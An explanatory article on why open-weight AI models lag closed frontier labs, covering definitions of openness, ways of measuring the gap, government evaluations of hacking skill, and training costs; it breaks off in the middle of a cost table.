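# Why open-source AI development tends to lag frontier labs: coordination costs and the copying problem

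## What open-source AI is and why it is said to lag

Open-source AI is artificial intelligence whose makers publish the model itself, so that other people can run, study and change it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the best-known AI products, instead keep their strongest models on their own computers and sell access to them. Publication was once normal. According to *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), an overview from the software analyst firm RedMonk, developers were already distributing trained models in 2012, and OpenAI did so with its first GPT model in 2018. That changed when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 and offered GPT-3 only through its own service in 2020. Since then, the models anyone can download have been some way behind the best closed models.

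One explanation is that open-source AI lags because of how it is developed. On this account, volunteers cannot fund or organise the largest training runs, and richer firms adopt whatever the volunteers publish. Judging this explanation requires knowing what a developer gives away when it opens a model, and who the developers are.

### Weights, training and compute

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, the weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. The program cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through many layers of multiplication by the weights, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes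 about AI models.

Training is the search for good values for the model's weights. In pretraining, the long first stage, developers run the model on an enormous body of text and check, at each position, what probability *p* it gave to the token that came next. The usual penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The training program calculates which way to move each weight to lower the average penalty, moves them all slightly, and repeats the process with the next batch of text. A model fresh from pretraining can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. In the later stages, called post-training, developers train the model on examples of good answers, and on tasks where a person or a program scores the result, until it follows instructions or operates software reliably.

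Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual calculations such as one addition or multiplication. Huang (2023), in *Open-source Language Models*, collected estimates of about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and 1.8 × 10²³ for BLOOM, an open model of 2022. BLOOM's figure is roughly 120 times GPT-2's. Compute can also differ widely between the two stages of training. BLOOM's training run used 384 NVIDIA A100 processors for three and a half months. A year later, a university group made the chatbot Vicuna by adjusting one of Meta's published models, which was much smaller than BLOOM. This took eight of the same processors one day, about a five-thousandth of the processor time.

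The Vicuna case shows that the weights matter because they store everything the costly stage of training produced. Anyone who has them, and enough hardware, can run the model on private machines, where its developer can't monitor or withdraw it. They can also alter the model. People continue training from the published weights to add a specialist vocabulary or remove the model's refusals, and they round the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on a laptop. A customer of a closed model sends text to a company and gets text back, and can do only what the company's service permits. Hardware still limits the use of open models, and RedMonk's analysts judge Kimi K3 too large to run locally in practice.

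### Open weights and full openness

People who download a model's weights usually cannot repeat its training. AI Central's short explainer *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* notes that the training data, code and method typically stay private. A model released with its weights is an open-weight model, whatever else its developer withholds. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code.

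The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published version 1.0 of an Open Source AI Definition. Under it, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information", a description of the training data good enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A developer may therefore describe some data without sharing it. The organisation's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends this choice with the example of medical records, which a hospital often may not legally share, and argues that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Some open-source advocates disagree because they think nobody can properly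 reproduce or audit a model without the data.

Even the looser standard excludes most famous models. When the Initiative's volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed, most of them made by non-profit groups. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data recipe that the Initiative asks for. Fully open models exist outside that group, but they are not at the top of the rankings. Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing weights, data and training code. The European Open Source AI Index, which checks each model separately for data, weights, code, documentation and licence, also lists models such as Ai2's Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3.

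Everyday usage ignores most of this. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit behind OLMo, told the newsletter Turing Post that the AI community now uses "open source" to mean downloadable weights, and that the old dispute over data and code has died down. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) applies "fully open" to any model under a recognised open-source licence, even though such a licence can cover weights whose training data nobody outside the company has seen. Headlines about open-source AI catching up therefore nearly always refer to open weights.

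### Four kinds of open developer

The groups that publish models differ even more than the models do.

Volunteer collectives come closest to the popular image of open source. Their contributors are mostly unpaid and rely mostly on borrowed computers. BigScience, the group behind BLOOM, involved more than 1,200 researchers over a year and a half, and the French government gave it time on a national supercomputer. EleutherAI, another collective, trained several widely used models before setting up a non-profit so that it could pay staff.

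Non-profit and public projects have salaried staff and depend on donations, grants and public computing centres. Ai2 is the leading American example. Lambert also counts the Marin project around Stanford's Percy Liang, LLM360 in the United Arab Emirates and the Swiss project among the groups that release everything. EleutherAI began as a collective and became a project of this kind, and BigScience used public money from the start.

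Decentralised networks try to train models without a central computing centre. Their organisers connect computers in many places over the ordinary internet to train one model together, and pay the owners for what their machines contribute, often in a cryptocurrency. Payment means the networks don't have to rely on goodwill, but the connections between the machines are still far slower than the cabling inside a data centre.

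Open-weight companies train models with their own staff and money, as frontier labs do, and then publish the weights. Examples include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China, and NVIDIA in the United States. These companies publish because they expect to benefit, and they can stop if that changes. Meta built its reputation in open AI on the Llama models, but in 2026 it released their successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model.

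Almost all claims about the strength of "open" models concern companies of this last sort. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, point out that well-capitalised private firms pretrained all of the strongest and most-used open models of the time. In May 2025 people were downloading Meta's Llama 3.1-8B about six million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, against 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia and 29,000 for Ai2's OLMo 2-7B. Downloads measure popularity more than quality, but the gap is wide enough to support the claim. Moonshot relies on paid engineers in one organisation, so if it catches up with OpenAI, that is no evidence that 1,200 volunteers could do the same, and trouble in a volunteer project is little evidence about Moonshot's prospects.

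### The argument for a lag

Stated as premises, the case that open-source development must trail the frontier labs goes like this:

1. Training a model at the frontier costs more than almost any group can raise without a large company or a state behind it.
2. Many small contributors cannot make up the difference by pooling their labour and machines, because dividing one model among separate people and separate computers wastes much of what they bring. These losses are the coordination costs.
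3. Whatever an open project publishes, richer firms can take up, combine with work they keep private, and sell, while publishing less in return. This is the copying problem.

Conclusion: open-source development stays behind the frontier labs, and its own successes do not close the gap.

The argument rests mainly on the first two premises. If money decides quality, and pooling cannot replace money, then open projects start behind. The third premise is meant to rule out the possibility that open projects might win on ideas. But a firm that only copies an open project ends up level with it, so to get ahead the firm must also add something private. The premise also requires closed firms to learn more from open projects than open projects learn from them. That is not obvious, because open developers learn from closed models as well, in part by training on their outputs (distillation).

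The argument also has a weak point in its step from cost to quality. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, is struck by how close open models have stayed to labs with far greater resources. He wonders whether this is due to scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its compute. If performance rises with the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same amount of performance, so a rival with a tenth of the budget may not be far behind.

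The premises also don't apply equally to all open-source developers. Most of the second premise does not apply to an open-weight company whose engineers and processors are each in one place, though the company may still have a smaller budget than OpenAI, and its rivals can study what it publishes. For a non-profit, the first premise matters most. For a paid network, the difficulty is the part of the second premise that concerns machines. All three premises apply to volunteers, so the conclusion is most plausible for volunteer collectives and needs separate support for each of the others.

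### "We have no moat"

A strong early statement of the opposite view came from inside Google. On 4 May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked internal memo under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A moat is whatever keeps competitors from taking a company's customers. Patel and Ahmad (2023) introduced the memo with a warning that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, and said the memo appeared within Google in early April. The published version includes a timeline running to 15 April, so it must be slightly later.

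Sernau's case begins with the leak of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta announced them on 24 February 2023 for approved researchers only, but within about a week the weights were circulating freely. Outsiders now had a capable pretrained model, and they improved it at a speed that alarmed him. He wrote that they were doing things with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

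The technique that made this possible was low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A large model stores its weights in big tables, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry, while LoRA leaves the original table alone and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full correction has nearly 16.8 million entries. Two thin tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, have 65,536 in total, which is 256 times fewer. Sernau wrote of reductions of up to several thousand times. The corrections are small enough to share easily, and they can be added together. One person can contribute a correction for dialogue and another a correction for reasoning, and their sum can express changes that no single thin correction could.

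From this Sernau drew the memo's central claim, that fast iteration on small models beats slow work on giant ones. Retraining from scratch throws away every improvement that people have added to the old model. He also argued that small, carefully chosen datasets were working as well as huge ones, that individuals could experiment under licences that would stop a corporation, and that Google could hardly keep secrets while its researchers kept leaving for competitors. As a precedent he cited Stable Diffusion, an image generator with published weights, which he thought had already made OpenAI's DALL-E increasingly irrelevant.

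Sernau's evidence was weaker than his tone suggested. Vicuna, which cost about $300 to train, reached "parity" with Google's Bard only in a comparison graded by another AI model, GPT-4, a method Sernau himself called suspect. Human judges compared ChatGPT with Koala, a Berkeley chatbot that cost $100 to train. They preferred Koala or had no preference in more than half of the comparisons, though ChatGPT kept a slight edge.

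The memo contradicts the three premises less than its title suggests. Sernau argued that outsiders did not need to pretrain a frontier model because Meta had already paid for one, not that they could afford to do it themselves. Most of the projects in his timeline started from LLaMA. The clearest exception was a family of models that Cerebras, itself a company, trained from scratch. He also accepted the copying problem, but saw it as an opportunity for Google. Meta, he wrote, had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor", since it could incorporate every outside improvement into its own products. He wanted Google to publish some small models and profit in the same way. He did deny that scale would stay decisive, and predicted that open alternatives would eventually eclipse both Google and OpenAI unless the companies changed course.

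After the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model rattled stock markets in January 2025, Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, argued in *We Have No Moat* (2025) that open source would win in AI as it had in much of software. Mozilla took the same side in July 2026, announcing that open models are ["no longer playing catch-up"]. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast the opposite in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected closed labs to pull away because they now made nearly all the progress in training methods and had stopped publishing it. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”*, an essay of 2025, quotes his forecast and objects that the gap was closing instead. Lambert is also pessimistic, although he builds open models for a living and campaigns for them. He expects them to keep trailing by some months because "resources normally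 determine the outcome".

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "open". Mozilla is comparing the best downloadable models with the best closed ones, and the downloadable ones come overwhelmingly from companies. Zemlin's examples are similarly mixed. He celebrated a Stanford team that turned an open model into a reasoning model in 26 minutes of training for $30, but added in brackets that the base model had obviously cost a lot more.

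## How the lag is measured and how large it is

Mozilla's claim that open models are no longer playing catch-up can be checked by comparing release dates. An open-weight model's lag on a given test is the time from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high to the publication of the open weights.

The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag for the main releases since May 2024. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the scale Raschka used. The first public closed model at that level, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 64 days earlier, on 1 September. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so Raschka put the lag on that day at 93 days, counted from the release of Claude Fable 5.1.

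The lag on day *t* is *t* − *c*(*s*), where *s* is the best open-weight score on that day and *c*(*s*) is the day a public closed model first reached that score. Until a better open-weight model appears, *s* and *c*(*s*) don't change, so the lag grows by one day every day. When a better one appears, *c*(*s*) moves to a later date and the lag drops, which gives a graph of the lag over a few years a sawtooth shape.

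A new closed model doesn't change the measured lag when it is released. On 3 December the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368, but Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 93 days behind even if Anthropic had never released Fable 5.2. That model will affect the lag only when an open-weight model reaches 368, and nobody knows how long that will take. The lag therefore measures how long an earlier closed lead lasted, and the present lead may last longer or shorter.

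The average lag over time is also longer than the lag on release day. Suppose a new open-weight leader appears every 90 days and is 60 days behind when it is released. The lag then grows from 60 to 150 days before the next release, for an average of 105 days.

Raschka found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier on its release in July 2024. The lag at release was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), 95 days for Kimi K3 (summer 2026) and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo (1 December 2026). All four models came from companies, not from volunteer collectives or paid networks.

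Even the release date is open to argument. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), planned to publish the weights on 27 July. Counting from the earlier date would shorten the lag by 11 days. In *Open models recap*, a podcast episode from that month, Lambert and Brand disagreed about whether the lag should be lengthened instead. Lambert argued that other companies might need another month before they could run and adapt a model as large as Kimi K3 at scale, whereas closed labs do that work before they announce anything. Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, replied that open-weight developers now give hosting companies the weights in advance, so most of the preparation is finished by the first day.

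### Putting different tests on one scale

A test is useful for a year or two, until the best models get nearly everything right and their scores barely differ. Comparing a model from 2024 with one from 2026 therefore requires a way to combine results from tests given to different models.

The best-known combined score is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but the company behind it changes the tests from version to version. Raschka used the same company's Progress Index instead, which is, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, an estimate of general capability from item response theory. Psychologists developed this theory for examinations in which students answer different questions. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a simple form of it. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that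 the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. The estimates for two models can be compared even if the models never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

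Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes a combined score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it plotted the best closed and best open-weight scores over time and measured how many months separated the two lines at each level both had reached. The average gap was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch rounded the average to three months in its headline.

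In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the first five months of the year and found a lag of four months. This time, for each day, its analysts took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test for significance, they repeatedly drew random samples from the real test results, allowing repeats, and recalculated every model's index each time. If the open-weight model beat the closed one in at least 5% of these samples, they treated it as having caught up.

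That rule favors open models. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The uncertainty in the scores can also be large. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, has an index of 151.6, between those of GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). But Epoch's interval for it runs from 148 to 159, and the top of that range is above the central estimate for GPT-5.5, which came out three days later.

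Epoch describes the 2026 gap as slightly larger than the earlier one. The evidence that the gap widened is weak, because four months lies well inside the earlier interval and Epoch had switched from averaging over scores to averaging over days.

Epoch also measured the gap in index points. On an average day in early 2026, the best closed model was 8 points ahead, with an interval from 7 to 11. Epoch compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart. The same index can therefore give a lag of four months or six months, or a gap about as large as OpenAI's gain over eight and a half months.

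### Why the same model gets different lags

Several measurements of the lag exist for both DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches every leading open-weight model with the earliest closed model at the same level on the Intelligence Index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures hacking skills. CAISI evaluated V4 Pro in May and GLM-5.2 in July, the latter in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The table shows which closed model each open-weight model matched and the time between their releases.

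| Tests | Source | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own choice | CAISI, quoting the developers | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, about 2 months | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, 2 months or less |
| Intelligence Index | yaroslavvb | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.2 months | GPT-5.4, 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | AISI | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months |
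| Simulated attack on a network | AISI | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, over 7 months | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months |
| General capability | CAISI | GPT-5, about 8 months | GPT-5.2, about 6 months |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of tests. CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, and committed to them before seeing any results. V4 Pro did very well on well-known public tests, beating Claude Opus 4.6 on all three sets of competition mathematics and scoring 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 91% for Opus 4.6. It trailed on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language and pass hidden checks. V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%. The result was similar on the restricted part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where the three scored 46%, 63% and 79%.

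Public tests might make open-weight models look better than they are for two reasons. First, some tests are now too easy. GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100% on the mathematics sets, so these tests can understate its lead over weaker models. Second, developers can train towards a test without using the actual questions, by building thousands of practice tasks that closely resemble them. Epoch AI thinks this is a plausible reason why open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, and warns that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too short.

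In 2026, analysts estimated the lag on 17 benchmarks by measuring the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open model crossing the same one. Open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on the eight private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the nine public ones. The comparison is rough because some of the "private" tests had partly leaked and many of the older scores came from the developers.

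Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, includes another test on a subject that developers were unlikely to have targeted in training. Epoch tested models on 60 photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. Between late 2025 and September 2026, the top score rose from 28% to 80%, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

Private tests can be unfair to open models because testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developer's own service and use another company's copy of the model, which may run badly. This is probably only a small problem for CAISI's result. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own rented processors with the developer's recommended settings, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. A stronger objection is that a few tests carry a lot of weight. CAISI weights its five fields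 equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only one of the nine tests that measured abstract reasoning. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 did not include that test, which may partly explain why its lag was six months rather than eight.

### Kimi K3 and everyday use

The widest disagreement was over Kimi K3. The day after Moonshot announced the model, Axios reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which is building the visible part of websites and apps. The ranking came from Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote. Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead.

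Moonshot had also published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Kimi K3 therefore did not beat Fable 5 on most of the tests, even though Moonshot had picked them. Analysts at SemiAnalysis calculated a higher composite score for Kimi K3 than for Fable 5 but still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to benchmarks being a weak guide to real work.

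Brand paid for Moonshot's most expensive plan and used Kimi K3 for programming. He told Lambert that its code was simpler and easier to read than that of OpenAI's models, but that a second pass with OpenAI's coding agent found unusual cases Kimi had missed. He put it at the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for such work. This is one person's impression, but it agrees with Raschka's index, since 95 days before 27 July is 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

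On this evidence, the Axios headline was about three months premature. Arena's voters were judging one kind of programming, at which Kimi K3 was excellent. Brand complained in the same conversation that whenever a new open model comes out, one side finds a benchmark on which the model has reached the frontier, and the other finds one on which it is a year behind. He admitted that he had done this himself.

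In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) says that open-weight models are less robust in use. They handle very long inputs less well, for example, and people using them as programming agents have to clear the agent's memory and start again more often. He assumes that Chinese developers concentrate on benchmarks slightly more than the leading American labs do, because they want to look as if they are always close behind. But he calls it "incredibly naive" to think this explains everything, because the models are strong by any standard.

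Lambert is more worried about accounting, law and health care, which OpenAI and Anthropic are moving into from programming. Training data in these fields is private, and there are almost no good benchmarks. He expects open models to struggle there, and an index made mostly of programming, mathematics and science tests would not show this.

### Hacking skills

Governments watch the lag most closely for hacking, because it is roughly the time defenders have before anyone can download a model with the same skills and remove its safeguards. One of AISI's two forms of test is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts per model at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best closed models of four months earlier, at every level of difficulty.

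The longer tests are simulated networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges. In one of them, The Last Ones, the model must carry out a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Across ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan, and it trusts the ranges less than the short tasks because there are fewer ranges.

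AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of 2025. CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills matched those of Opus 4.6, which agrees with the lower figure. But the same assessment gives reasons not to assume the gap will keep narrowing. On a test of building working attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

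AISI says that in April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it has seen, and that GLM-5.2's results don't indicate whether open models will make similar jumps. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into its own index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

Kimi K3 did not immediately repeat those jumps. In the preliminary tests reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it performed significantly below the most recent closed models. In October 2026, Epoch AI named GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model on its hacking index, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That gap is at the upper end of the range AISI found in July, so it is hard to say that the lag in hacking has kept shrinking since.

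### Whether the gap is closing

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (SemiAnalysis, 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues make the strongest case that it is. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling from 2022, reasoning models from 2024, and agents, which operate software on a user's behalf, from 2025. They chose a few benchmarks for each era and ran most of the tests themselves. On each benchmark, they gave the era's best result 100 points and scaled the others relative to it, then averaged the benchmarks with equal weight. Finally, they measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era.

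In the first era, the comparison began with Meta's Llama 2 70B at 39.9 points and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75.7. Open models did not close that gap until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The reasoning era began with OpenAI's o1-preview, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 caught up after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

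Unlike Raschka's lag, this is the time open developers took to overtake the first leading model of each era, and by then the closed labs had usually released newer ones. OpenAI and Anthropic released a leading model every 213 days on average in the first era and every 51 days in the third. So open developers could overtake the first model faster in later eras and still be as far behind the newest one.

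The results also depend on the benchmarks, which Cloutier and colleagues admit they chose partly by taste. Raschka's index puts the original DeepSeek-R1 level with a closed model from 130 days earlier, which matches OpenAI's release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024. On the SemiAnalysis benchmarks, the original R1 was still 12 points short, and the update that closed the gap came four months later. Because there are only three eras, moving one date by four months could undo the halving.

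Within months, it became clear that extrapolating from such figures is risky. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) plotted how the lag on the Intelligence Index had shrunk since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, offered the date as a joke, then tested it against all 18 benchmarks for which Artificial Analysis supplied data.

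The lag averaged over those benchmarks was just under five months, and its trend was almost flat for the whole period. In coding, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks the lag had grown moderately. An index that gives coding a lot of weight will therefore make it look as if open models have nearly caught up. In February, Lambert had named coding as the one field where he expected open models to stay close, since there is plenty of public code to learn from and a program can check the answers automatically.

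On 3 December itself, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index, still far from zero. That index is related to the scale Dborin extrapolated but different from it, so the measurement is not an exact test of the line.

Older figures vary even more. In 2024, Epoch counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months. A few months later, it rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tie that lasted until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. But yaroslavvb found that the gap on the Intelligence Index was widest in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus, released 9.8 months earlier. Epoch's figures put the same DeepSeek model ahead of the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A trend line that starts at the December peak shows the lag shrinking quickly, while one that starts with Llama 3.1 shows it growing.

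In February 2026, Lambert estimated that the lag was about six months and "holding steady", and he thought a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future. By July he was less sure, telling Brand that he had expected rising training costs to widen the gap but that it seemed to be narrowing. The analysts who separated private from public benchmarks concluded that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since on both kinds of test. Together, the measurements support a lag of three to nine months that has not clearly grown or shrunk since early 2025, with coding as the main exception.

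### Closed models that nobody outside can use

All these figures measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes public. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch says its estimate may also be too short because the leading labs hold back some of their best models for safety, business or competitive reasons.

The delay between the end of training and release can be long. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Mythos, the model behind Anthropic's Fable 5, finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5's score and was 177 days behind it on 3 December. Counting from the assumed end of training instead would put Ergo about 291 days behind.

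Open-weight developers have had much shorter delays between finishing a model and releasing it. According to Lambert, Chinese companies used to publish a model within hours or days of finishing it, so measuring the lag from the end of training instead of from release would lengthen it by nearly the closed lab's full delay. Cloutier and colleagues use the GPT-4 figure to argue that release delays can't explain why catch-up times fell, because closed labs held models back for longer in 2023 than in 2026. That is a fair point about the trend, but it doesn't shorten the gap between what OpenAI or Anthropic has in-house and what anyone can download, which is the relevant gap for judging who is ahead in research.

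### Chinese and American open-weight leaders

The best open-weight models now come from China, and the American ones are further behind. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was at the level Fable 5.1 had been at in September, and Ergo was at the level Fable 5 had been at in June.

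CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is a lag between countries, since it compares the best public models from the United States with the best from China, open or closed. This makes little difference as long as anyone can download the strongest Chinese model, but it would matter if Chinese companies began to keep their best models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3.6 Max.

On a podcast around the start of December, Brand and Lambert said Chinese open-weight models usually lag by four to six months and American ones by eight to nine. They estimated that a newly released American model lagged by about six months, and Lambert said it was the first to come close to the Chinese range.

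## What a frontier model costs and who pays for open ones

The argument that open models lag starts with cost, and outsiders know far more about costs than they did when Sernau wrote his memo. Two Chinese open-weight companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts. Anthropic filed to sell shares in the United States in October. Ai2 has counted the processor time used for its Olmo 3 models, including time spent on experiments, which companies almost never disclose.

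### The final run and the experiments before it

The quoted price of a model usually covers the final training run, which produces the released weights. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's technical report, gives the example of DeepSeek V3 at $5.576 million and explains that such figures leave out much of the cost.

Outsiders can estimate the price of a run from its compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, use this formula:

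cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per hour

Peak speed is the most FLOP a processor can perform in a second, utilisation is the share of that speed it actually reaches, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. NVIDIA's H800, a chip sold to Chinese companies, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation in pretraining and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% and $2, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.1 million processor-hours and costs about $2.2 million. At the extremes of their ranges, the same run costs $1.2 million or $5.6 million, so these estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

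The final run is also the smaller part of the cost. Ai2 trained its largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, on 1,024 NVIDIA H100 processors and evaluated the finished reasoning model about 56 days after training began. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), the final runs for the whole Olmo 3 family took 1.49 million processor-hours. Experiments, failed runs and comparisons of different settings took another 6.85 million, or 82.2% of the total. That additional work would have occupied the same 1,024 processors for about 280 days. At Denain and Wu's rental prices, the final runs would have cost between $2 million and $4.5 million and the whole project between $12.5 million and $25 million, excluding staff pay.

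Experiments took up a much larger share of the compute for Olmo 3 than they had a year earlier, when Morrison and other colleagues found that experiments used about half the compute for a set of models with simpler training. The difference comes mainly from post-training. A project that only pretrains a model has one long cycle of testing, whereas Olmo 3 had at least six stages, each with its own data, settings and goals. Experiments took 68.5% of the processor time in pretraining and more than 91% in every later stage.

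Reinforcement learning, the post-training stage in which a program scores the model's attempts at problems, is itself expensive. Olmo 3's reasoning models had to generate new answers throughout this training, and the answers averaged over 10,000 tokens. The processors that update the weights sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for those answers. Post-training the 32-billion-weight reasoning model used 17 times as much energy as post-training the chat version.

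Data adds to the cost. Ai2 used a further 4.9 million processor-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by models. Morrison and colleagues leave these hours out of the 82.2% because Frontier's AMD chips are not directly comparable with the H100. Companies' data costs are harder to estimate. Lambert argues in *What comes next with open models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that the most valuable material is now the practice environments in which a model learns to operate software, and that closed labs can hide these much more easily than they can hide a model's answers.

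Denain and Wu found the same pattern in company finances. They took each company's spending on research compute and estimated how much of it went into the final runs of released models:

| Company and period | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
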